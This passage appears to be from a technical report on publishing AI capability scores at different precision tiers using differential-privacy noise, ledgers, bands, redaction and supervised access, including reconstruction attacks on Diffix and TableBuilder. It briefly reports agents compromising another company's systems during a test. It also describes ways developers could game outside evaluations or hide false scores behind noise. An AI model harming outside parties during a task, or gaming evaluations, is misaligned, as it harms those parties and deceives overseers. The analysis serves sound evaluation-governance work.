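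Gadotti and colleagues tested this attack on their own implementation of Diffix with four datasets, assuming an attacker who knew between 6 and 40 facts about each target. The attack correctly inferred a secret yes-or-no attribute for 87.0% to 97.0% of all records. A version designed to ask fewer questions needed at most 32 per person. It could target 55.4% of people and was right about 91.7% of those it targeted. On one dataset, the attack did just as well after the researchers replaced the secret attribute with random values, so it wasn't simply guessing from the other facts.

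Aircloak responded to an earlier version of the attack in a blog post. According to Gadotti and colleagues, the company acknowledged the attack but said that the necessary conditions were rare in the datasets it had examined. The researchers disagreed and developed the stronger version, which itself checks whether those conditions hold. Later versions of Diffix came with a public list of attacks. *Specification of Diffix Dogwood* (Francis, 2021), first written for a bounty programme in 2020, sets out the attacks that one such version was meant to resist.

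A developer could make the same mistake with a capability test. Suppose its system adds the same noise to the answers to any two questions that match the same solved tasks. A customer asks how many virology tasks the model solved, and then how many it solved excluding task 57. If the two answers differ, the model must have solved task 57. To prevent this leak, the noise has to depend on the question and a secret key, never on the results.

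### The Australian census tool

TableBuilder is an online tool from the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) that lets people build tables from census data. Asghar and Kaafar (2020) describe its rules in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*. The tool adds a small random number within a fixed range to each count and shows very small counts as zero. Table cells that cover exactly the same people get the same noise. Users can choose only from preset categories, which makes the tool much more restrictive than Diffix.

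The Australian Bureau of Statistics' user guide *Confidentiality and relative standard error* (2021) explains that TableBuilder calculates a table's true total and adds separate noise to it, because summing the noisy cells would also sum their errors. This gives users more accurate totals, but it creates the same weakness that undermined the subscores above.

*Averaging Attacks on TableBuilder*, a blog post about the research, illustrates the attack using the men in one suburb, sorted into seven age groups. An attacker splits the age groups into two sets and requests the total for each. The sum of the two totals is the number of men in the suburb, plus noise. Splitting the groups differently gives the same number with new noise, because each set covers different people. Seven age groups can be split in 63 ways, and averaging the 63 sums removes most of the noise. To find the number of men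 in their seventies, the attacker repeats the process without that age group and subtracts the result from the first average.

Asghar and Kaafar tried this on synthetic data, using the tool's noise algorithm set to add or subtract at most 2. With 400 questions per count, they recovered all 107 counts in one column exactly, including those hidden as zeros. With 100 questions per count, they got 104 right. On a US census extract with noise of up to 5, they recovered about 93% of the counts with 500 questions per count. For ethical reasons they did not attack the live census tool, so the results show that the algorithm was weak but not that anyone's census answers leaked.

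They also showed that an attacker could work out the range of the noise even if the ABS kept it secret. Keeping the noise level secret therefore protects very little, and publishing it helps honest users.

In March 2019, the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS)'s *Response to criticism of ABS TableBuilder tool* called the academics' claims "incorrect and alarmist". It pointed out that the tool does not hold the entire census database, that users must register, and that staff watch for suspicious patterns of use. A month later, the *ABS response to TableBuilder article* said that the agency had worked with the researchers and taken steps to address their "theoretical vulnerability". A spokesperson quoted in iTnews' *Algorithm flaw meant Census responses could be identified* listed the steps as less detail in some versions of the tool, stricter terms of use and regular checks of the logs,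 and said there was no evidence that anyone's privacy had been compromised. The agency told Asghar and Kaafar that it would also limit the number of questions per user. *ABS Perturbation Methodology Through the Lens of Differential Privacy*, by ABS staff Bailie and Chien, compared the agency's noise with differential privacy, but the 2021 guide still describes totals with separate noise.

These measures make an attack harder to carry out and easier to notice, but they don't fix the weakness in the noise itself. Asghar and Kaafar doubt that checking logs can be reliable, because an attacker can mix harmful questions with ordinary ones and detecting harmful combinations is computationally infeasible in general. Log checks may work better for a developer with five known regulators than for a public website.

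In the example, suppose the developer sorts its 200 tasks into eight techniques and lets the public ask how many tasks were solved in any combination of them. Each answer has noise of 12 tasks, or 6 points of the overall score. The eight techniques can be split into two groups in 127 ways, and adding the answers for the two groups gives an estimate of the overall score. A member of the public who asked all 254 questions and averaged the 127 estimates would have a score with noise of about 0.75 points, which is more precise than the regulator's figure.

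### Why more questions need more noise

The two attacks exploited particular designs, but a more general result explains why fixing one flaw at a time isn't enough. In 2003, Dinur and Nissim studied a database of n entries that adds noise to its answers. According to *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2018), they showed that a simple method can reconstruct all but a small fraction of the database if the noise grows more slowly than the square root of n.

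Suppose a regulator may choose any set of tasks and ask how many the model solved. It repeatedly picks about 100 of the 200 tasks at random and gets a noisy count for each set. The method treats each count as an equation, roughly equal to the sum of the outcomes in that set, with 1 for a solved task and 0 for an unsolved one. With enough equations, a computer can find the 200 outcomes that fit best. If each answer has fresh noise of 2 tasks, 400 questions would be enough to get about 96% of the outcomes right, and 1,000 would usually reveal all of them. With noise of 12 tasks, it would take about 29,000 questions, which a script could easily send to an online service.

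*The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) describes the general form of these attacks. The attacker turns whatever the data holder has released into approximate linear equations, then solves them for the secret values.

Cohen and Nissim carried out such an attack on Diffix in a test environment, as part of Aircloak's bug bounty programme. Diffix didn't let analysts name the people they wanted to count, so the attackers had to select random groups another way. Gadotti and colleagues explain that the attackers used mathematical functions that Diffix allowed in questions, and that Aircloak then restricted those functions. *Diffix Elm* (2022), which describes a later version, still lists reconstruction as a known attack on data that include an identifier made of random characters, because an analyst can use the identifier to pick out groups. A developer that gives each task a random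 code should therefore not let anyone filter by that code.

Asghar and Kaafar found a similar limit for averaging attacks, where the noise must grow at least in proportion to the square root of t to withstand t questions. Composition gives the same rate. If a regulator's total ρ for one task must stay at 0.125, a single count needs noise of 2 tasks. With ten questions that might all involve the same task, each answer needs noise of 6.3 tasks, and with 100 questions it needs 20.

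A developer therefore cannot accurately answer unlimited questions and still protect individual results. Four subscores, or a fixed table with 20 cells, provide far too few numbers for a reconstruction attack. The risk arises when recipients can choose the groups themselves and keep asking questions.

### A ledger for each recipient and each table

The multi-analyst database system in *DProvDB* uses noisy tables of counts, called views, to answer questions that were not fixed in advance. In the example, one view might list the number of solved tasks in each subject and another the number for each technique.

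The system keeps a ledger with a row for each analyst and a column for each view, and each cell records the privacy loss that analyst has caused on that view. An administrator sets limits for each row, each column and the whole ledger. When an analyst asks a question and states how accurate the answer must be, the system works out the smallest loss that would allow that accuracy. It answers if the loss fits within all the limits and refuses otherwise. The decision depends on the accuracy requested and the losses so far, never on the data, so a refusal reveals nothing about the results.

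The ledger below applies this to the example and lists losses in ρ for one task. A loss of 0.125 corresponds to noise of 2 tasks in each count, and a loss of 0.014 corresponds to noise of 6 tasks.

| Recipient | By subject | By technique | By number of steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Foreign institute | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Customers | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.028 |
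| Everyone pooling | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Within a column, the pooled loss is the largest entry, because the noise is correlated. Across columns, the losses add up, because each view has its own noise and every task appears once in each view. The agency and the institute can therefore learn more together than either could alone. If they knew the results of all the other tasks, they could together guess the remaining result correctly 67% of the time, compared with 64% for either alone.

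*DProvDB* correlates the noise by keeping one accurate noisy copy of each view hidden from everyone and adding more Gaussian noise to it to make each analyst's copy. In tests with six analysts, this let the system answer about two to four times as many questions as a version with independent noise, for the same total loss. With two analysts, the advantage was marginal. The tests used census records and synthetic business data, with thousands of randomly generated questions per analyst, so a developer that answers a dozen questions a year should expect a much smaller gain.

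The design is a poor fit for tiers because it makes each analyst's copy separately from the hidden one, which is like adding separate noise to the regulator's figure for each customer. It guarantees only that analysts who pool their copies never learn more than they could from the hidden copy. A developer can keep the ledger but should produce the copies in a chain, adding noise to each copy to make the next.

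*DProvDB* also assumes that laws or regulations forbid analysts from sharing answers, and treats collusion as a breach. That assumption doesn't fit regulators that may lawfully exchange results, so for them the bottom row of the ledger is the row that matters. The developer would have to choose the views and limits in advance, keep the ledger for as long as the tasks are in use, and sometimes refuse a regulator's question, which could be the hardest of the three.

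### Separate limits for one recipient and for everyone

Taylor and colleagues handle each request as it comes instead of fixing the views in advance. For each one, the data holder limits what the recipient may learn from its own answer and what someone holding every answer so far could learn. An algorithm then finds the most accurate answer that meets both limits, given exactly what the data holder has already released.

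In a test of the algorithm on census records, four recipients asked in turn for education, income, age and then education again. On the repeated request, where the algorithm could reuse the first answer, a method that ignored earlier releases was equally accurate but leaked substantially more in total. On the second and third requests, that method gave more accurate answers at the two looser settings for the individual limit, because no pooled limit capped its total leakage.

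The limits are not differential privacy guarantees. Taylor and colleagues measure leakage by mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the data, in bits. This average can be low even if a release occasionally reveals everything. A system that published all 200 task outcomes once in every thousand releases, and otherwise published nothing, would leak at most 0.2 bits on average, which is below two of the three individual limits in their test. In differential privacy, this counts directly as a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure.

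The method also requires the data holder to know how likely every possible dataset is. The researchers could calculate this from the data for the census records, but a developer with one new model would have to guess from older ones. The calculation grows quickly with the number of earlier releases. If the developer protects only the overall count, which has 201 possible values, three earlier answers with 201 possible values each give about 8 million combinations. If it tries to protect the outcomes of all 200 tasks, the method isn't feasible in this form.

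A developer can still record both limits, measured in ρ, in its ledger without using the algorithm. Taylor and colleagues also suggest extending the method to limit what particular groups could learn together. This would suit a developer reporting to two agencies that are known to exchange results.

### When a regulator asks a follow-up question

The EU's AI Office and outside reviewers already hold the exact results, so the developer can answer their questions exactly. Questions from agencies that receive noisy figures are harder to answer. Suppose the state agency in the ledger has the tables by subject and by technique.

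| The agency asks | What the developer does | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| How many biology and chemistry tasks did the model solve in total? | Adds two noisy counts that the agency already has | None |
| Could the subject table be more accurate? | Combines the old table with a fresh one | The new table's ρ minus the old one's |
| How did the model do on tasks with many steps? | Gives it the institute's table | 0.125 for the agency, none for everyone pooling |
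| Did the model solve task 57? | Refuses, or gives the exact answer in confidence | Noise can't make this answer both useful and private |

The developer should check what it has released to all recipients, not only to the agency, as the third row shows. Reusing the institute's table raises the agency's total from 0.25 to 0.375 but leaves the pooled loss unchanged. A new table with fresh noise would raise both.

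The developer can also reduce the number of follow-up questions by asking regulators what they want to know before it runs the test. If they want results by subject and by number of steps, it could release one table that combines four subjects with three ranges of steps, so that each task falls into one of 12 cells. For a total ρ of 0.25, each cell would have noise of 1.4 tasks. Totals added up from the cells would have noise of 2.4 tasks for each subject and 2.8 for each range of steps, compared with 2 for both if the developer released two separate tables at the same total ρ. The totals would be modestly less accurate, but regulators could also see how the model did on long biology tasks, which neither separate table would show.

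## Accounting for what recipients learn elsewhere

Recipients rarely rely on the developer's noisy figures alone. They also read its announcements, see which safeguards it switches on, and may test the model themselves. The privacy loss ρ measures only what the noisy figures reveal, so even if the developer runs its noise chain correctly, recipients may still be able to estimate the score easily with the help of these other sources.

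### What the guarantee promises

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a promise to the people in a dataset that taking part in a study will not affect them, whatever other information is available. Outside information does not make the noisy figure more revealing. In the example, a public figure of 58% is about 1.6 times as likely if the true score is 62% as if it is 65%. A reader who thought the two scores equally likely becomes 61% sure of the lower one, and a reader who was already 90% sure of it becomes 93% sure. The figure gives both readers the same evidence, and the second ends up more certain because of what they already knew.

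In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter goal, that nobody should learn anything about a person from a database that they could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor, in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet a natural version of this goal, because an attacker may have side information. Suppose a leaked memo tells a journalist that an unreleased model solved 20 more tasks than the released one. When the developer publishes the released model's score, the journalist can add 10 points to estimate the unreleased model's score.

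### A true statement about the threshold

Suppose the public's figure is 71%, and the developer truthfully adds that the model's true score is below its 65% threshold. From the figure alone, a reader with no prior view would estimate the true score at 71%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The developer's statement rules out every score of 65% or more, leaving only the lower tail of the bell curve.

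Let y be the figure, σ the noise and t the threshold, and let β = (t − y)/σ. Let λ be the height of the standard bell curve at β divided by the area to the left of β. Then

estimate = y − σλ

standard deviation = σ√(1 − βλ − λ²).

Here β = (65 − 71)/6 = −1 and λ = 0.242/0.159 ≈ 1.525. The estimate is 71 − 6 × 1.525 ≈ 62%, with a standard deviation of 6 × √(1 + 1.525 − 2.326) ≈ 2.7 points. The reader now has a better estimate than a customer whose figure has 3 points of noise.

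| Public figure | Estimate after the statement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 56.6% | 4.9 points |
| 65% | 60.2% | 3.6 points |
| 71% | 61.8% | 2.7 points |
| 75% | 62.5% | 2.2 points |

The statement reveals most when the noise has pushed the figure to the wrong side of the threshold. Readers get a better estimate than the customers' tier allows whenever the figure is above about 68.7%, which happens in 13% of releases. When the figure is 58%, the statement moves their estimate slightly further from the truth.

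A yes-or-no answer that the developer calculates from the exact score has no finite ε. The threshold is 130 tasks, so the answer is always "below" for 129 solved tasks and never "below" for 130. These two results are adjacent, and the ratio of their probabilities of producing "below" is infinite. An attacker who knew that the model had solved 129 of the other 199 tasks would learn from the answer "below" that it had failed the last one.

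If the developer calculates the answer from a noisy figure instead, the answer is post-processing and reveals nothing beyond that figure, but it may be wrong. With a public figure of 71%, the developer would have to announce "above" while knowing that the model was below. The developer must also use the figure for the recipient's own tier. An answer based on the regulator's 62.6% would give the regulator no new information, but it would reveal more to the public than the public tier's 6 points of noise should allow.

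Several exact answers can reveal the whole score. The example has 201 possible results, so eight well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the score. Even two can narrow the range considerably. For example, OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol met its "High" cyber threshold but not its "Critical" one, which gives readers a lower and an upper bound.

The coalition guarantee still holds if everyone hears the statement, because the regulator can still simulate the rougher figures. It fails if the developer tells one customer in confidence, who then knows something the regulator doesn't.

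The developer should usually make the statement anyway, because whether a model has crossed the threshold matters more to the public than its score. But the developer then has to stop describing the public's uncertainty as 6 points.

### Describing the protection that remains

The US Census Bureau had a similar problem in 2020, when it added noise to its demographic counts but had to publish each state's total population exactly. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2025), in *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics*, explain that an attacker can rule out every dataset that contradicts an exact total, so the noise protects only the differences between the remaining datasets. They consider this compatible with differential privacy, which has allowed some exact facts from the start, such as the number of records.

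*Subspace Differential Privacy* (2021) is more cautious, warning that exact facts can cause extra leakage even if they are already public, and that the usual guarantee then no longer fully holds. Cho and Awan (2024), in *Formal Privacy Guarantees with Invariant Statistics*, redefine adjacency to compare only datasets that match the published facts. By their analysis, the 2020 census gave weaker protection than the Census Bureau advertised.

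In the example, the statement "below 65%" leaves every result from 0 to 129 solved tasks possible. This range includes the true result, 124, and its neighbours, 123 and 125, so the public's ρ for one task stays at 0.0035.

The loss can grow if the exact total leaks. Suppose customers have the noisy subscores for the four subjects and then learn that the model solved exactly 124 tasks. Changing the outcome of one task would contradict that total, so the nearest possible alternative differs in two tasks, with one more solved and one more failed. If those tasks are in different subjects, two subscores change by 2 points each, not just one, so the customers' ρ doubles from 0.056 to 0.111.

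Bailie and colleagues also warn of "privacy theatrics", in which a data holder advertises a strong answer to one question about its protection while weakening its answer to another. A developer can avoid this by putting the exact facts on the label, for example "ρ = 0.0035 for one task, among results below 65%".

### Safeguards that everyone can see

A developer that never mentions the threshold may still reveal through its actions whether the score is below it. If it releases the example model with its old safeguards, anyone who knows its policy can infer that the score is below 65%, and the calculation above applies unchanged.

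Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company will not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A pause in internal work on an unreleased model could therefore suggest a Critical result.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It later delayed parts of the model's development and release, and planned to offer advanced cyber work first to a small group of testers. OpenAI explained these decisions publicly, but outsiders who noticed them could have guessed the reason without the explanation.

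Such guesses can be wrong. OpenAI also paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents compromised another company's systems during a test. It did so to secure its training infrastructure, and Astra was not involved in the incident. Someone who saw only the pause might have mistaken it for a sign of Astra's test results.

The developer could hide the result by applying the strongest safeguards to every new model, but this would disrupt legitimate users' work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some of that work, including defensive security.

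The developer could instead base the decision on the regulator's noisy figure and leave a margin for error. If it acted whenever that figure reached 62%, it would miss a model that scored exactly 65% only about 0.1% of the time. The decision would be post-processing of that figure, so nobody could learn more from it than the regulator already knew. But half the time, a model that scored 62% would get the stronger safeguards without needing them. The developer should not weaken or delay a safeguard to keep a score secret.

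### When missing information is a signal

When results are alarming, the Frontier Model Forum lets developers restrict the main findings, the names of the models, example tasks and the methods of analysis. A developer may also hide the specific field it tested, so readers who see "biology" in a report where earlier ones had "virology" could suspect an alarming result. If a developer has five models and names only four, readers can work out which one it left out.

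How much readers learn depends on how often the developer withholds harmless results. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. The developer withholds the score 80% of the time if it has and 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons, if it has not. When the score is missing, the chance that the model has crossed rises to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%.

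When the score appears, the chance falls to about 5% even before anyone reads the number. Dwork and Roth likewise point out that refusing to answer a question about a database can itself reveal information.

The Forum's approach still makes sense for exploitable weaknesses, because revealing that a weakness exists usually does much less harm than explaining how to use it. For instance, OpenAI announced that Astra had found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during a test, and said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers.

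For ordinary scores, the developer can avoid the signal by deciding before the test which ones to publish, in how much detail and when. If it later has to withhold something dangerous, it should assume readers will notice.

### Outside evaluators' results

A developer cannot add noise to other people's measurements. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, reports Zero Energy results for both models with their safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. Once these results were public, noise in OpenAI's own scores would have hidden very little.

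Outside evaluators also publish details that a developer might want to report less precisely. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in an earlier simulated attack, compared with 16 for the next best model. Irregular reported that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of its hardest challenges.

Another organization's test can reveal information about the developer's private score even if it uses different tasks. Suppose an institute runs 200 tasks of its own, drawn from the same broad range as the developer's 200. Each score has a sampling error of about 3.4 points, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. The institute's published score is therefore a better guide to the developer's private score than a public version of that private score with 6 points of noise. A reader who combines the institute's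 score with the noisy public one can estimate the private score to within about 3.8 points.

The public figure is even less useful for judging the model's general ability. The institute's score has an error of 3.4 points, and adding the developer's public figure reduces that error only to 3.1.

Outside tests also give recipients a new reason to pool information. If the regulator and the institute combine their results, the regulator's total error for general ability falls from 3.6 points to about 2.5. The chain cannot prevent this gain, because the institute's score comes from new evidence. The gain is probably good, since both bodies want to know what the model can do.

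### Recipients' own tests

Anyone with suitable access can run a public benchmark. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Adding noise to that score would not hide it from a customer who could repeat the test.

OpenAI was concerned about contamination (the model might have seen the answers in training), so it built an internal version with 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, a program that runs JavaScript in web browsers. Outsiders can't repeat that exact test, so noise could protect its results. But each task is worth 5 points, and a reader who knew the other 19 outcomes could guess the last one correctly 66% of the time, even with 6 points of noise. Someone else could also build a similar test from the same public disclosures.

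Customers usually test a model with its safeguards on. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests. A customer may therefore get a low score because the model refused, but a high score shows that the model has the capability. OpenAI's published cyber results came from a version with special access for defenders, which ordinary customers could not use.

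Open-weight models, which anyone can download, shorten the time for which some test results are worth keeping secret. In 2025, AISI found that they were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyber capability, and a later evaluation found a smaller gap. AISI cautioned that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, attackers will have less reason to care about the exact score of any one company's model.

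### Deciding whether noise still hides anything

Noise remains useful for results that outsiders can't measure.

| What to protect | Why outsiders can't measure it | When the protection may end |
|---|---|---|
| Results on private tasks | They do not have the tasks | Someone leaks the tasks or builds a close copy |
| Capability without safeguards | Ordinary access includes the safeguards | An evaluator publishes results with safeguards off |
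| An unreleased model | Only the developer and chosen testers have it | The developer releases the model |

The last kind of protection may be brief. OpenAI first said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and it released the model on 3 September. Noise could have protected Astra's scores for less than four weeks before outsiders could test the model themselves.

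Before choosing a tier's noise, the developer should ask:

1. What exact facts will readers have, including threshold statements and claims such as "our most capable model"?
2. What could someone who knows the safety policy infer from the safeguards, the release date and the limits on access?
3. Will the report leave anything out because of the result?
4. Who else has tested the model, or could do so soon, and how similar are their tasks?
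5. How accurately could a reader estimate the score from all this without the developer's figure?
6. Would a more precise figure make any harm more likely, given that estimate?

If the answer to the last question is no, the developer needs only enough noise to hide the outcome of a single task, about 0.7 points in the example.

Suppose the developer releases the example model with its old safeguards, and an outside institute reports a score of 60% on 200 similar tasks. Readers can then estimate the developer's score with a standard deviation of about 3.9 points before the developer publishes anything. If the developer then publishes a figure of 58%, the standard deviation falls to about 3.3 points. The developer chose 6 points of noise to keep the public's estimate rough, but the institute's report already gives readers a more precise estimate than the public figure alone would.

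## Choosing between noise, rounding, redaction and supervised access

A developer can also give recipients different amounts of detail without adding noise, by rounding a score into bands, redacting parts of a report, or letting an evaluator see the exact results under supervision. The table compares these three methods to nested noise.

| Method | Does collusion pay? | Can anyone check the result? | What happens after a re-test? | What can a recipient do with it? |
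|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested noise | Not beyond the best tier | Only with the exact score or a cryptographic proof | Averaging makes estimates more precise | Estimate the score with a known margin of error |
| Nested bands | Not beyond the best tier | Anyone with the exact score can | An unchanged score gives the same band | Be certain of a range |
| Redaction | Only if versions omit different things | Anyone with a fuller copy can | New text may reveal what the old text omitted | Use the remaining text in full |
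| Supervised access | Yes, if the evaluator talks | The evaluator can | The evaluator has to come back | Rely on the evaluator's judgement |

### Rounding into bands

Suppose the developer gives the regulator a 5-point band, customers a 10-point band and the public a 20-point band. For a score of 62%, they receive 60 to 65, 60 to 70 and 60 to 80. (Each band includes its lower edge but not its upper one.) If a reader thinks every score in a band is equally likely, the standard deviation of their uncertainty is the band's width divided by √12, which is 1.4 points for the regulator, 2.9 for customers and 5.8 for the public. This is roughly the same precision as in the noisy tiers.

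Recipients who pool their rounded results also learn no more than the regulator already knows. If the regulator's band is 60 to 65 and the customers' band is 60 to 70, the regulator can work out the customers' band from its own. This works whenever every band edge in the rougher tier is also an edge in the finer tier.

Customers can combine bands that don't nest to learn the score much more precisely than any one band shows. If one customer receives 60 to 70 and another receives 56 to 64, together they know the score is between 60 and 64. That leaves 8 possible results, compared with 20 for the first customer alone and 16 for the second. Ten customers whose 10-point bands each start one point apart could narrow the score to 62% or 62.5%. The developer should therefore fix one set of band edges before the test and use it for everyone.

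Rounding has several advantages over noise. A correct band always contains the true score, whereas a 95% range misses it one time in 20. The developer can place a band edge at its 65% threshold, so the regulator knows for certain which side the model is on. Bands can also be narrow near zero and wider elsewhere, which avoids the problem fixed noise has with very low rates. If a score stays at 62%, every report gives the same band, so readers can't get a more precise score by averaging reports.

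The main weakness of bands is the sharp jump at each edge. Someone who knew the other 199 outcomes could sometimes deduce the last one from the band, as they could from an exact statement about the threshold. The chance of this is roughly one in ten when the edges are 10 tasks apart, as in the regulator's bands.

Band edges also cause problems after a model update. If the score rises from 69.5% to 70%, customers see the band change from 60–70 to 70–80, although the model solved only one more task. Customers who know that the update moved the score by at most 2 points can infer that both scores are within 2 points of 70%.

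With noise, one extra task changes the probability of each published figure only slightly, wherever the score lies. The developer can also keep a running total of privacy loss across subscores, follow-up questions and later reports. Rounding has no comparable total, so the developer would have to check every new combination of bands for overlaps.

The drawback of noise is that recipients get a figure they know is inexact, and some will object. Alabama, for example, sued in 2021 over the noise in US census data. The loss of accuracy is worst for small datasets. *PAC to the Future* (2026) notes that adding enough noise to these for reasonable privacy can make the information almost impossible to use.

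### Redaction and selective sharing

Redaction suits secrets that aren't numbers. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which they had found while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies disclosed that the weaknesses don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, but not how they found them. Readers could still act on the statement by switching to those standards sooner, as both companies are doing.

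Sometimes a few recipients need the full detail. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, an effort with 11 other organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to secure critical software. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, then unreleased, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. A software maker has to know exactly where a flaw is to fix it, so a less precise report would be useless.

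Redacted versions can nest just as bands do. If the developer makes each shorter version by cutting more from the longer one, readers who compare copies learn nothing that isn't in the fullest copy. But if customers get the results without the methods and journalists get the methods without the results, they can combine their copies to recover the whole report. Later reports can also undo a redaction. If a developer leaves out the virology score but later publishes the total and every other subject's score, readers can calculate the missing one.

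### Supervised access

An evaluator who sees all 200 outcomes can check the developer's score exactly, and one who can also run the model can check whether the test was any good. To protect its secrets, the developer can use non-disclosure agreements, on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of which files each visitor opened. Charnock and colleagues list these as possible safeguards, all of which depend on the evaluator's good conduct.

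Evaluators, like developers, have information they want to keep private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, say a privacy problem arises when one side needs information that the other wants to hide. The problem is mutual when this happens in both directions. A developer may want to hide its model's weights, training data and safeguards, all of which could help an evaluator. The evaluator may want to hide its test tasks, while the developer wants to watch the test to make sure the evaluator stays within agreed limits.

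Evaluators usually send their tasks to a model on the developer's servers, where the developer could record the tasks and later train on them. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of tasks and held back the fully private set.

A developer that knows a test in detail could also prepare for it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering position and speed, and ran their emission controls properly only during those tests. An AI developer usually knows when outsiders are testing and controls which version of the model they get, so it could submit one version and release another without having to detect the test. Giving every version an identifier would help users check whether they have the version the evaluator tested, if they can trust the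 identifier.

Hiding the test from the developer makes it harder for the developer to help the evaluators. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but argue that evaluators could get much of the same benefit from deeper access and more information while staying more independent.

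Keeping tasks private may also make scores more useful. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. In the simulation, private tasks narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers intend the simulation to generate hypotheses, so it only weakly supports keeping tasks private.

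Secure computing could reduce how much developers and evaluators have to trust each other. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs a program without showing its contents to the computer's owner. However, according to Bucknall and colleagues, two proposals for auditing models with zero-knowledge proofs assume that the developer can see the whole audit. A trial of secure enclaves hid the model's weights from the evaluator but revealed its architecture, and the system could only run benchmarks. Charnock and colleagues say these tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large computations.

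A neutral intermediary who sees both sides' secrets would need no new technology. But the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the same organisation.

Supervised access is also slow, and the evaluator has to repeat the work for every important new model. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

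### How noise can hide a false report

If a developer publishes a false score band, anyone who later sees the exact score can prove the band was false. Noise makes a false figure much harder to expose. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, warn that a dishonest publisher can invent a figure and blame the noise for any discrepancy. The publisher can also justify keeping the noise secret, because revealing it would reveal the data.

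Suppose the model scored 68%, above the threshold, but the developer invents a public figure of 58%. With 6 points of noise, an honest release would produce a figure that low about 5% of the time, so the figure alone would not prove that the developer invented it. The same lie would be much harder to hide in the regulator's figure, because 1 point of noise would almost never produce a 10-point error.

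The developer could also cheat without making up a number, by drawing the noise for the public score ten times and publishing the lowest result, which would on average be about 9 points below the true score. Every draw would come from the correct distribution, so testing the software would not expose the fraud.

### Letting an auditor see the score

The easiest check is to give an auditor the exact score and all the published figures. In the example run, the auditor would subtract the exact score of 62% from each figure and find total noise of +0.6, −3.3 and −4.0 points. This check doesn't require the developer to keep a separate record of the noise.

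This proves that the developer reported plausible figures, but not that it drew the noise fairly. Over several reports, the auditor can check whether the errors average close to zero. If the noise was drawn fairly, the average error of nine figures released to the public should have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer had lowered every figure by 6 points, the average error would typically be three standard deviations below zero. For a single report, the auditor needs evidence of how the developer chose the noise.

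### Committing before drawing the noise

A cryptographic commitment is a string of characters that the developer publishes to fix a value without revealing it. The developer can later open the commitment to show the value. A good commitment is hiding, meaning nobody can work out the value from the string, and binding, meaning the developer can't open it to a different value.

One way to commit to a value is to combine it with a long secret random number and publish a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the two. The random number is essential for a capability score because, without it, anyone could hash all 201 possible results and see which one matched.

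Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026) reports that Anthropic published SHA-3 hash commitments for flaws in the FreeBSD operating system that Mythos Preview had found but Anthropic had not yet disclosed. Anthropic could later prove that it had known about a flaw when it published the commitment, without helping attackers in the meantime.

For a noisy score, the developer would follow these steps:

1. Commit to the 200 outcomes and to a secret random number, and publish the commitment.
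2. Wait for a public random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. Combine the two random numbers into a seed, and use it to generate the noise for all three tiers.
4. Publish the figures, and open the commitment to an auditor, who repeats the calculation.

For step 2, *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a proposal to use a NIST service that publishes 512 random bits every minute. The developer can mix these with bits from other sources, and the result will be random as long as at least one source is random.

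The order of the steps matters. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation and the Role of Dropout Attacks* (2026) uses the same order for surveys in which people randomise their own answers. Each participant commits to an answer and a share of the randomness before receiving the server's share, so the participant can't choose the noise and the server can't work it out.

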